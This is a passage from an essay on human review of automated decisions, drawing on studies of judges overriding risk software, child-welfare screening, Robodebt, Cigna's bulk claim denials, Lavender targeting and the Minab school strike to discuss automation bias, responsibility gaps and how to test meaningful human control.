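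On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the software, and almost 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random. *Man and machine* puts the number of judges at 62, so the 10 percent who did better than the software are about six people. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the article published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

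The better and weaker judges overrode the software at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had similar politics and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference was in how they used information the software didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warning signs in the officer's report, such as a threat to somebody's safety. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

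In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race. Both groups were paying attention to context, as defenders of human judgment ask, but only about one judge in ten seems to have known which parts of it mattered.

Software beat most judges in this city but lost to the judge in Dane County. The two studies used different tools, judges and tests. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Wisconsin recommendation as it stood, including its cut-off, and treated needless cash bail and needless release as equally serious errors. A tool that ranks defendants well can still fail that test if its cut-off is too low. Angelova and colleagues left out the cut-off and tested only the ranking. Software could therefore rank defendants by risk better than a court's judges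 do and still recommend jailing too many of them.

Judges may properly consider more than risk at sentencing, which makes their overrides harder to evaluate. *Man and machine* describes work by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on Virginia, where age, marriage and employment predicted more lenient departures from the software's advice. Some of this leniency may be equity, since a judge could openly say that she spared a man prison because he had a steady job. But Stevenson and Doleac also found that departures tended to give Black defendants longer sentences, which no judge could defend in an opinion. The power to override the software allows both kinds of departure.

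Stevenson and Doleac also found that the software's influence in Virginia declined over time, which suggests that judges were not becoming dependent on it. *Man and machine* concludes that the evidence from courts shows modest effects and no sign of over-reliance. That seems fair for judges, who hear from both sides and don't usually have a manager counting how often they override the software. It would be rash to assume the same of a benefits officer who has to finish 50 files in a few days.

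Professionals who resist a tool may still change how they work because of it, in ways that a count of formal overrides would miss. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin, who observed a police department and a criminal court. They found that staff resisted the tools, and that where the tools did take hold, discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the organisation.

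### Experiments outside the courtroom

Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran more tightly controlled experiments in 2019, in which members of the public predicted defendants' behaviour with or without an algorithm's assessment. Those who saw the assessment predicted more accurately than those who did not, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The assessment also affected predictions for high-risk Black and white defendants differently. Participants could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. People in that position cannot aim their overrides at the algorithm's errors, so *s* will not be much larger than *f*.

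More recent research has cast doubt on the finding that COMPAS is no more accurate than online workers. *Man and machine* attributes the workers' success largely to the immediate feedback they received after each prediction, which judges don't get. In later studies without that feedback, people were considerably less accurate.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on many kinds of task in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mostly in tasks that required choosing between options, while tasks that involved creating something tended towards gains. The combination usually did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. That is roughly what the formula predicts, since a more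 accurate machine leaves fewer errors for people to fix and more correct answers for them to overrule. However, the experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and most tested systems that are now old.

Professionals do not reliably avoid the problem. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations hired worse employees. In another study they cite, most of doctors' departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. Radiologists who received an AI's predictions became more accurate on average only if they also received information about the patient's background.

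Catching discrimination is one of the main reasons people want human reviewers, but they may be particularly poor at it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. This is understandable because each reviewer sees one applicant at a time, and a rejected woman's file may look ordinary unless someone compares it with those of accepted men. The participants' own prejudices also influenced their decisions.

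Reviewers can also become less attentive as a machine becomes more accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, a result driven by the more experienced recruiters. To use invented numbers, if a machine is right 94 percent of the time and a bored reviewer corrects a tenth of its errors without overruling any correct answers, the final decisions are right 94.6 percent of the time. Accuracy is about the same if the machine is right only 85 percent of the time but an alert reviewer corrects 70 percent of its errors and wrongly overrules 1 percent of its correct answers. An agency that improves its software may therefore benefit less than it expects if its reviewers pay less attention.

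### The call workers in Allegheny County

The most encouraging evidence for human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have been given a score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records, that estimates the risk to the children. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home is high enough, the screen marks an investigation as mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

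For some time the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, often returning zero where the records contained something, so some families received the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 calls before and after the tool arrived.

The workers took the tool seriously. They still investigated about 45 percent of calls overall, but among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. But they did not follow the tool blindly. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 that should have been higher, they investigated almost 60 percent of the families, compared with about 30 percent of other families with the same displayed score. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since social workers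 later offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, and in 15 percent of the others in that range.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They chose not to investigate 34 percent of the cases that the screen labeled mandatory, and 43 percent of those it labeled by mistake. If rejecting a correctly calculated label were always an error, these decisions would improve accuracy only when roughly four labels in ten or more were mistaken. But the county never meant the score to decide cases by itself, and a worker might have good reasons not to investigate a high-risk family, such as an investigation that had just ended.

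A "mistaken" score here is one that differed from what the program should have calculated. The study doesn't show that workers noticed anything wrong with the scores, or that they could detect cases where the program worked properly but was still wrong about the family. If they relied partly on the call and the records, and the records were correct, their decisions would have followed the correct score to some extent anyway, with the same result for the children as if the workers had spotted the fault.

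De-Arteaga and colleagues talked to the county's staff about why review had worked. Their suggestions are plausible, but the study could not test them. The workers had time to check the original records, which still had the correct version of the information the software had misread. They also knew what the caller had said. They had learned to make these decisions before the software existed, which will not be true of people the county hires later. The screen gave them a number but no explanation, so they had no easy substitute for reading the file.

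The bail judges had some of these advantages too. They saw a report with facts that the software did not use, and many had years of experience, but most of them still did worse than the software when they overrode it. The type of error may partly explain this. In Allegheny County, the software's error involved information already in the records, which a person could check. The bail judges had to predict what a defendant would do in the next few months, which they could not look up. The extra facts they had about him could improve that prediction or mislead them.

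The welfare agency's question is closer to the one in Allegheny County, because whether a claimant qualifies is a fact about the present. A caseworker can check whether a missed assessment coincided with a hospital stay. She is much less likely to improve on a forecast that a claimant will be fit for work by the spring. If the agency asks her to review both, it might find that she corrects errors about claimants' present circumstances but adds errors to the forecasts.

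In an earlier paper on Kentucky, Albright traced a widening racial gap in pretrial jailing partly to judges who overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable racial difference in how willing the county's call workers were to follow the tool. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share that workers investigated also did not appear to depend on how poor the family's neighbourhood was.

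### Whether reviewers feel responsible

None of these studies measured whether the reviewers felt that the decisions were theirs, which Susienka would consider at least as important as the error rate. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't blame me* with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, the screen listed six possible actions, and an AI greyed out those it classified as unsafe. It left six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever they did, and they then rated their own responsibility.

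People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and thought they had understood less and done less to cause the crash. They made better decisions than the other groups in the earlier rounds because the AI had left them only the correct action. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible people felt and no difference to their accuracy.

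It is less clear whether the people with one option shifted responsibility to the machine. Faas and colleagues report a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups in how responsible participants thought the AI was, but they write in the abstract that such judgments did not change. Views of the developer's responsibility stayed about the same in every group. The participants were online volunteers flying an imaginary drone, and someone who had helped take away a real family's income might feel differently.

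A reviewer can feel responsible for a decision without exercising judgment. A designer could put one sensible option and one absurd one on the screen, and the reviewer might feel that she had made a choice. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. A reviewer who approves all 10,000 recommendations without opening a file might also feel responsible for every one, but that would not help the 600 claimants with wrong decisions.

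The participants with one option had a formal veto, since they could reject the action the AI had left them. A human in the loop who can only approve or refuse has the same power. But rejecting the action did nothing to save the drone, and participants across all the groups rejected every available action in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. At the welfare agency, refusing a recommendation at least keeps the claimant's payments coming. If refusing instead left the claimant's file in a queue with payments suspended, the caseworker would be in much the same position as the participants with one option.

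## Who answers when a reviewed decision goes wrong

A caseworker who approves a wrong recommendation may deserve blame, but how much depends on what she could have done to prevent the mistake. She may have had the hospital's letter and an afternoon to review the case, or only an hour to review 50 files. Some offices have no caseworker. The people involved in Australia's Robodebt scheme, in claim denials at the insurer Cigna and in Israeli targeting in Gaza had very different chances to prevent a mistake.

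### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used software to search for people it had overpaid. Claimants reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office had a yearly figure. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the software divided the yearly figure by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result didn't match what a claimant had reported.

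Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then stops work and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. She has earned A$13,000, so the software assigns A$500 to every fortnight and counts A$6,500 as income she hid while on benefits. Students were especially exposed to this mistake because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

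Staff used to check such mismatches by hand, often by asking employers for payslips. The scheme moved most of that work to claimants, who had to prove they owed nothing, sometimes years later. By Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. In most cases the department had not assigned anyone to review the debt, so no reviewer could have stopped it.

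People higher up could have stopped the whole scheme, and some of them had the information they needed before it began. In November 2014 lawyers told the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". LSJ reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice at the time to the department building the system. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that several oversight agencies later held inquiries and a tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases. But the tribunal did not publish those rulings, and each one helped only the person who brought the case. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, five years after the legal advice.

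By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Information Age gives a higher figure of 526,000 for people who received notices. Some borrowed money or emptied their pension savings to pay. The commission heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

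Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). She called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and, in a sealed chapter, recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct, but it could not penalise those who had already left. The national anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate the people referred to it, but reversed that decision in 2025.

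To prevent Robodebt's unlawful debts, a human reviewer would have needed the authority to ask for a payslip and to drop the debt when it showed that the claimant had told the truth. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", while noting that Robodebt was not technically AI. That summary is a little too simple, because a clerk told to divide annual income by 26 would have raised the same debts more slowly.

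### Bulk denials at Cigna

Cigna's doctors did have that sort of authority. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) described a system called PXDX. Software checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna would cover the test or procedure. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches. Internal documents indicated that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took about ten seconds.

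At that speed, all 300,000 refusals took 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 70 doctors over the two months. Whoever decided how many doctors to assign could have calculated this.

Many American states expect a doctor to consider a patient's case before an insurer refuses payment on medical grounds. A former executive told ProPublica that some people at Cigna had worried the system was legally unclear, and that the company's lawyers approved it. A doctor could have opened a file or refused to sign a batch, but doing so would have made her much slower than her colleagues.

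Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PXDX as a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI and speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests. It also said the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. The point about timing is fair, because a patient with an unexpected bill for a blood test is better off than one whose insurer refuses to cover an operation, but she still has to pay the bill.

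Cigna's defence that the tool is simple doesn't justify the doctors' signatures. If comparing two codes is enough to settle a claim, a doctor's signature adds nothing, and Cigna could ask lawmakers to let software refuse such claims openly. If a claim needs medical judgment, 1.2 seconds is far too short. In both cases, a patient would take the signature to mean that a doctor had considered her case when, on ProPublica's account, the doctor probably hadn't.

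Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and a federal judge let part of one case go ahead in 2025. State regulators and members of Congress also asked the company for explanations. No regulator appears to have disciplined any of the doctors.

### Lavender

The reviewers described in the reporting on Lavender had a little more time for much graver decisions. Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published in +972 Magazine, drew on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. They said the system scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at one stage it marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and estimated that the system was about 90 percent accurate, and the army then approved its wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each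 target, mostly to make sure it was a man.

That check would catch only one kind of mistake. Since the armed groups consist of men, a woman on the list had to be an error, but a man who shared a militant's nickname or had acquired a militant's old phone would pass. If a tenth of the 37,000 were errors, as the sample suggested, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed. The officers would have known roughly how many names were wrong without knowing which ones.

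The Israeli military denies most of this. It told the *Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. In both accounts a person approved every target, but the accounts differ on what that person did before approving it. Records of individual reviews might settle the question, but the military has not published any.

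If the officers are right, an analyst could reject a name he doubted but had almost no information that could give him reason to doubt it. Their commanders, who had much more power, chose to accept an error rate of about 10 percent and, the officers said, allowed strikes on junior militants that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. (The army says it assesses proportionality for each strike.) No one appears to have been publicly disciplined for how the army used Lavender. By contrast, when Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024, the army dismissed two officers within a week. It had identified the people who ordered that attack, and the killing of foreign aid workers had caused an international outcry.

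### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation based largely on unnamed officials, reports that two American Tomahawks killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168, but there is no final count, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

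The best-supported cause is stale data. The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American targeting files still classified it as a Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls separated the school from the compound by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a soccer pitch. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting.

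Human checks did not keep the school from being targeted. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally taken part in American targeting. But the administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within a day. Officials told Bloomberg that target lists that once took staff hours to prepare now took minutes. US Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have raised doubts about the school.

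AI played some part, though how much is uncertain. The military ran its target lists through Maven, Palantir's software for combining more than 150 kinds of data. The officials said some personnel relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. The investigators could not say why those personnel expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the work said the company has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

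Nothing published so far shows that a machine chose the school. The wrong classification existed before the site entered Maven. It is not public what role Maven played in making the site a first-day target, who approved it, what they saw or how long they looked at it. The reason for the strike is also disputed. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a UN fact-finding mission says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, but officials cited by Bloomberg emphasised the old classification.

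The interval between the missiles also matters, because a long one might have given someone time to call off the second. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) mentions reports that it was about 40 minutes. But a munitions expert quoted in Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* thought the images suggested that the school and the compound were hit at the same time or nearly so.

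The UN mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. It found that the school was the intended point of impact and that the United States had been reckless, not just negligent, because it acted despite a substantial risk that the building was civilian. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected it. The Pentagon's own investigation was nearly complete by October, but officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November 72news.ru, relaying a report in *The Atlantic*, said the causes were still not public.

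### When nobody can fairly take the blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. An engineer who writes every rule in a program can usually predict what it will do, but a system that keeps learning may come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias argues that it would then be unfair to blame either of them.

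Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could do such things. The commander sent it out, but she did not choose that target and could not have known that the aircraft would choose it. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong.

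Somebody always chose to use the machine, and that person is often, but not always, at fault when it goes wrong. If the commander knew that it might attack people who had surrendered and sent it out carelessly, she was reckless, and if she should have known, she was negligent. But she may have done everything properly. Suppose tests show that the aircraft attacks a wrong target once in 10,000 missions, while human pilots do so once in 100. She would be right to send it, and if it then attacked a wrong target, she would have killed innocent people without being at fault.

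That would be a real responsibility gap, and Danaher might welcome it if the choice were tragic. It would also resemble the familiar case in which a patient dies after a careful surgeon performs a sensible operation, and nobody deserves blame.

None of the four real cases fits this description well. Robodebt's formula was simple division, and officials had reason to think it was unlawful. Cigna's staff could measure how many seconds each review took, and Lavender's users reportedly had an estimate of its errors. People foresaw the mistakes, or easily could have. The officials who described the Minab investigation blamed a series of smaller decisions that added up, and each participant can point to someone else. The analyst recorded the change, the targeting staff expected Maven to catch old data, and Palantir says that checking the data was not its job. A victim's family could hear an answer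 like these from everyone involved, although several of those people may be partly at fault.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, criticizes attempts to close the gap for concentrating on making weapons comply with the law. She traces the word "responsibility" to a Latin root that implies a pledge in return, and takes it to mean answering to the people an action affects. On this view, the careful commander still owes the dead soldiers' families an answer. The commander can tell them what happened and why she thought the risk was acceptable, just as Williams's lorry driver might visit the child's parents without confessing to a crime.

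### When the wrong person takes the blame

The technology researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in an automated system the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The operators thought the valve was shut, and early accounts stressed their errors.

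Sometimes the person in the crumple zone did do something wrong. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, though federal investigators found that its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk and that the company had done too little to keep its safety drivers attentive. The objection to Vasquez's treatment is that she took nearly all the blame for a failure that was only partly hers.

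A responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame, whereas a crumple zone puts the blame on someone who had little control. The same mistake can lead to either. If a welfare agency wrongly ends a woman's payments, its director can say that a caseworker approved the decision, and the caseworker can say that the software recommended it. Nobody answers for the mistake if the public accepts both excuses, but the caseworker takes all the blame if it accepts only the director's. An agency that hires a reviewer so that somebody will be accountable may therefore replace a responsibility gap with a crumple zone.

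One way to divide the blame is to ask how many mistakes the reviewer could have caught. Properly checking all 10,000 of the agency's recommendations would take three full-time caseworkers. If the agency employs only one, she can check a third of the files, which will contain about 200 of the 600 mistakes. The other 400 would get through even if she worked perfectly. It would be fair to question her about any of those 200 she missed, but whoever decided to hire one caseworker instead of three is responsible for the other 400.

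By this standard, the Cigna doctors probably deserve more blame than Lavender's analysts for what they signed. Their medical licences gave them an independent duty, and they could have looked up a patient's record. A wartime analyst with 20 seconds and a list of names had less to look at, and his superiors wanted more targets. But his decisions could do far greater harm, so he had a much stronger reason to refuse to work that way. Automation bias doesn't excuse reviewers who know they aren't checking.

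### Fewer victims or more justice

A responsibility gap does not show that people should reject the machine. In Danaher's comparison, the soldier chose 200 wrong targets and the weapon chose 50. The families of the soldier's victims might at least demand that he explain himself, and a court might punish him. The families of the weapon's victims might have nobody to accuse. The weapon does less harm, but its victims seem less likely to get justice.

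Put like that, choosing the soldier is hard to justify. People have a claim to redress because they had a right not to be harmed. Allowing 150 more wrongful killings so that a court can respond to them properly would put redress ahead of the right it depends on. If the weapon and the soldier did equal harm, the prospect of justice could reasonably decide the matter. It might still do so if the difference were small, though there is no formula for how small.

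The comparison also overstates how much justice people get from human deciders. Soldiers act in fear and on bad information, and courts often excuse them for it. If the soldier had a fair excuse in 180 of the 200 cases, only 20 families would have someone to blame, and choosing the weapon would sacrifice justice in far fewer cases than it first appeared. People took part at every known stage leading to the attack on Minab, but nearly nine months later the victims' families had not even received an official explanation.

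Compensation is easier to arrange than blame because it doesn't require anyone to have done wrong. A law could require the state, or whoever benefits from a machine, to pay for the harm it does. An army could also ask a commander to accept responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does. Victims would then always have someone to turn to, but the commander might be taking the blame for a weapon she couldn't control.

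A court can't justly punish somebody who did nothing wrong, and an apology means little from a person who had no part in the act. If a machine makes the decision and everyone around it has been careful, its victims lose both forms of justice, however much money they receive. Whether that loss is bearable probably depends on how many other people the machine has kept from harm, though that would be hard to tell a victim's family.

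### Whether an institution can answer

A simple answer is to blame the organisation that deployed the machine. It chose the software and the number of reviewers, and it can usually afford to pay compensation. It can also reopen every similar case, which no single caseworker could do. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can, through its procedures, form judgments that differ from those of its members, so it makes sense to hold the organisation itself responsible.

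Robodebt's failures cost A$565 million, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted the commission's recommendations at least in principle. But taxpayers, including some who had received the unlawful notices, paid the money rather than the officials who ignored warnings. Some of the most senior of those officials had left before anyone could demote or fine them.

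Damages also encourage care only if victims claim them. Suppose each successful claim costs the welfare agency $3,000, and that three caseworkers would cost $150,000 a year and prevent half of the 600 mistakes. If 200 people claim, the agency pays $600,000, and the caseworkers would save it $300,000, twice what they cost. If only 50 claim, the agency pays $150,000, and the caseworkers would save it just $75,000. A director thinking only of the budget would then not hire them, and the agency would keep making 600 mistakes.

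A caseworker with a conscience might worry about the other 550 people. An organisation can't worry, but its managers can set up procedures that do part of the same job. An auditor can look for mistakes that nobody has complained about, and a special office can object before a decision takes effect. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams did something similar when they mapped where civilians were and worked out less dangerous ways to attack a target. Leaders can cut such safeguards, though, whereas a person can only ignore her conscience. According to the Los Angeles Times, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut a number of the Pentagon teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in all.

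Australia's welfare officials had something similar in 2014, when their lawyers gave them the right answer. The advice made no difference, because it did not reach the people building the system, and the people who did receive it let the proposal continue. An institution's conscience, if it can be called that, seems to work only when particular people are willing to act on what it reveals, so blaming the institution alone overlooks whether those people acted.

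Politicians can also make an individual answer for an institution, though rather crudely. The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026) reports that a resolution to impeach Hegseth mentioned Venezuela, Yemen, his treatment of a senator, and the cuts to civilian protection before the Minab strike. On 10 November the House of Representatives voted 211 to 204 to send the resolution to a committee, which effectively killed it, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. Passing the resolution would not have established who approved the school as a target.

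Before the software goes into use, the welfare agency could have one senior official sign a statement of the error rate she accepts and the number of reviewers she will pay for. She would be answerable for those two choices, and the agency would not have to pretend that she made every decision. The woman in intensive care would still lose her payments because of a mistake the official never saw. But the official could truthfully tell her, "I accepted that this would happen to about 600 people", and the woman could ask why there was only one caseworker.

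## Designing and testing human review

Three caseworkers would give the woman in intensive care a better chance than one would, but only if their review could change what happens to her. Campaigners against autonomous weapons call this requirement "meaningful human control", though for years nobody explained in detail what it meant.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their definition of such control on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an act if the process that produced it can respond to reasons and is their own. A man who sees someone collapse in the street and knows he ought to help lacks control if his agoraphobia keeps him indoors. Someone who settles a serious matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because she chose to rely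 on the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as one more part of how people act, and apply both conditions to the people and machine together.

Their tracking condition requires the whole arrangement to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts those reasons depend on. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the outcome would have been different too. They give the example of a program that correctly told wolves from huskies in photographs, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

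Their tracing condition is that at least one person, somewhere in the design or use of the system, understands both what the system can do and that others may fairly hold them to account for it. Suppose the engineers at the invented welfare agency know that the software misreads one hospital's letters but expect the caseworkers to notice, while the caseworkers expect to be blamed for mistakes but think the software reads every letter correctly. The condition isn't met, because no single person has both kinds of understanding, even though the two groups have them between them.

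This definition requires more than being in the loop, since a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop. But it doesn't require anyone to consider each case. The reasons that count may be a legislator's or a designer's, so an agency with no caseworkers could pass if its software applied the law properly and one official understood and answered for it. Susienka would want more than that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that people can use a controlled system for bad ends. A commander who knowingly sends a weapon on an unlawful attack is guilty because the weapon is under her control.

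A system can also follow people's immediate reasons but miss their larger ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) repeats another philosopher's example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges exactly when it should, but ignores the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the agency's software could apply the rule about missed assessments perfectly and still defeat the rule's purpose, which was to find out who can work.

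### Turning the conditions into checks

An agency can test tracking by changing one fact in a file and checking whether the decision changes. Adding a letter that shows the claimant was in hospital should change the decision, but changing her postcode should not. The test has to cover the caseworker as well as the software, because the arrangement still tracks if the caseworker notices what the software missed. The two versions must go to different caseworkers, since anyone who saw both would remember the first, and the agency needs many such pairs to average out the ordinary differences between caseworkers. The agency can also test whether its decisions respond to changed reasons. If it decides in March that fainting in the waiting room counts as attending, its April decisions should apply that rule.

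Someone has to specify beforehand which facts should matter and how often the arrangement must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave both open, so two people who accept their definition could disagree about whether the agency meets it.

For tracing, an auditor can pick decisions at random and look for the person who meets the condition. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for people who run programming software, proposes doing this in two passes. In the first, the auditor asks everyone the organisation calls accountable to try to reject, stop or reverse a real action. At the agency, a caseworker would try to keep a payment going, and the auditor would check whether the money arrived. In the second, the auditor asks the system's actual users, operators, reviewers and owners about tracking and tracing, and compares their expectations with the written policy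 and the records of what happened. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) likewise combines questionnaires with measurements of behaviour, for drivers of partly automated cars. Neither questionnaires nor behavioural measurements are enough alone, since people can feel responsible for decisions they hardly influenced.

Testing human review requires good records. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends recording who made a decision, when, on what authority, what information they had and what they changed. Most offices probably record only the name and the time. Without a record of what was on the screen, nobody can tell a month later whether the caseworker had the hospital's letter.

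### The time a review takes

The simplest check is to compare the hours the reviews need with the hours reviewers have. At 30 minutes a case, the agency's 10,000 recommendations take 5,000 hours, and a full-time reviewer has about 1,500 hours a year, so the agency needs 3.3 reviewers. If it hires three, they can read 9,000 files, and the 1,000 unread ones will contain about 60 mistakes. If it hires one to read everything, she has nine minutes a file. At 1.2 seconds a case, the average ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors, all 10,000 would take 3.3 hours.

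Human reviewers can have far less time than they need, as they do at a court in Los Angeles. When a company sues over a debt and the debtor doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, report that the court sends its staff as many as 30,000 such requests a year. Its attorneys have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen legal requirements. Law students trained by the researchers took 14.1 minutes a case to do the same checks. For 30,000 requests, that would take 7,050 hours a year, compared with the attorneys' 2,000.

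The researchers also examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4 percent, a defect, such as a debt that was too old, should have prevented any judgment. In 10 percent, the company should have been awarded less, and in 32 percent, it should have had to correct errors before receiving a judgment. Experienced attorneys presumably work faster than students, but probably not three and a half times as fast at the same standard.

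### Judging before seeing the recommendation

A caseworker who has time to read the file could form her own opinion before seeing the software's recommendation. Seeing it first might make her less willing to admit she doesn't know, when she could instead telephone the hospital for more information. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people declined to answer 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent of the time with it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that a recommendation changed how much evidence people required before deciding, even though their accuracy stayed the same, and that expertise didn't prevent this change.

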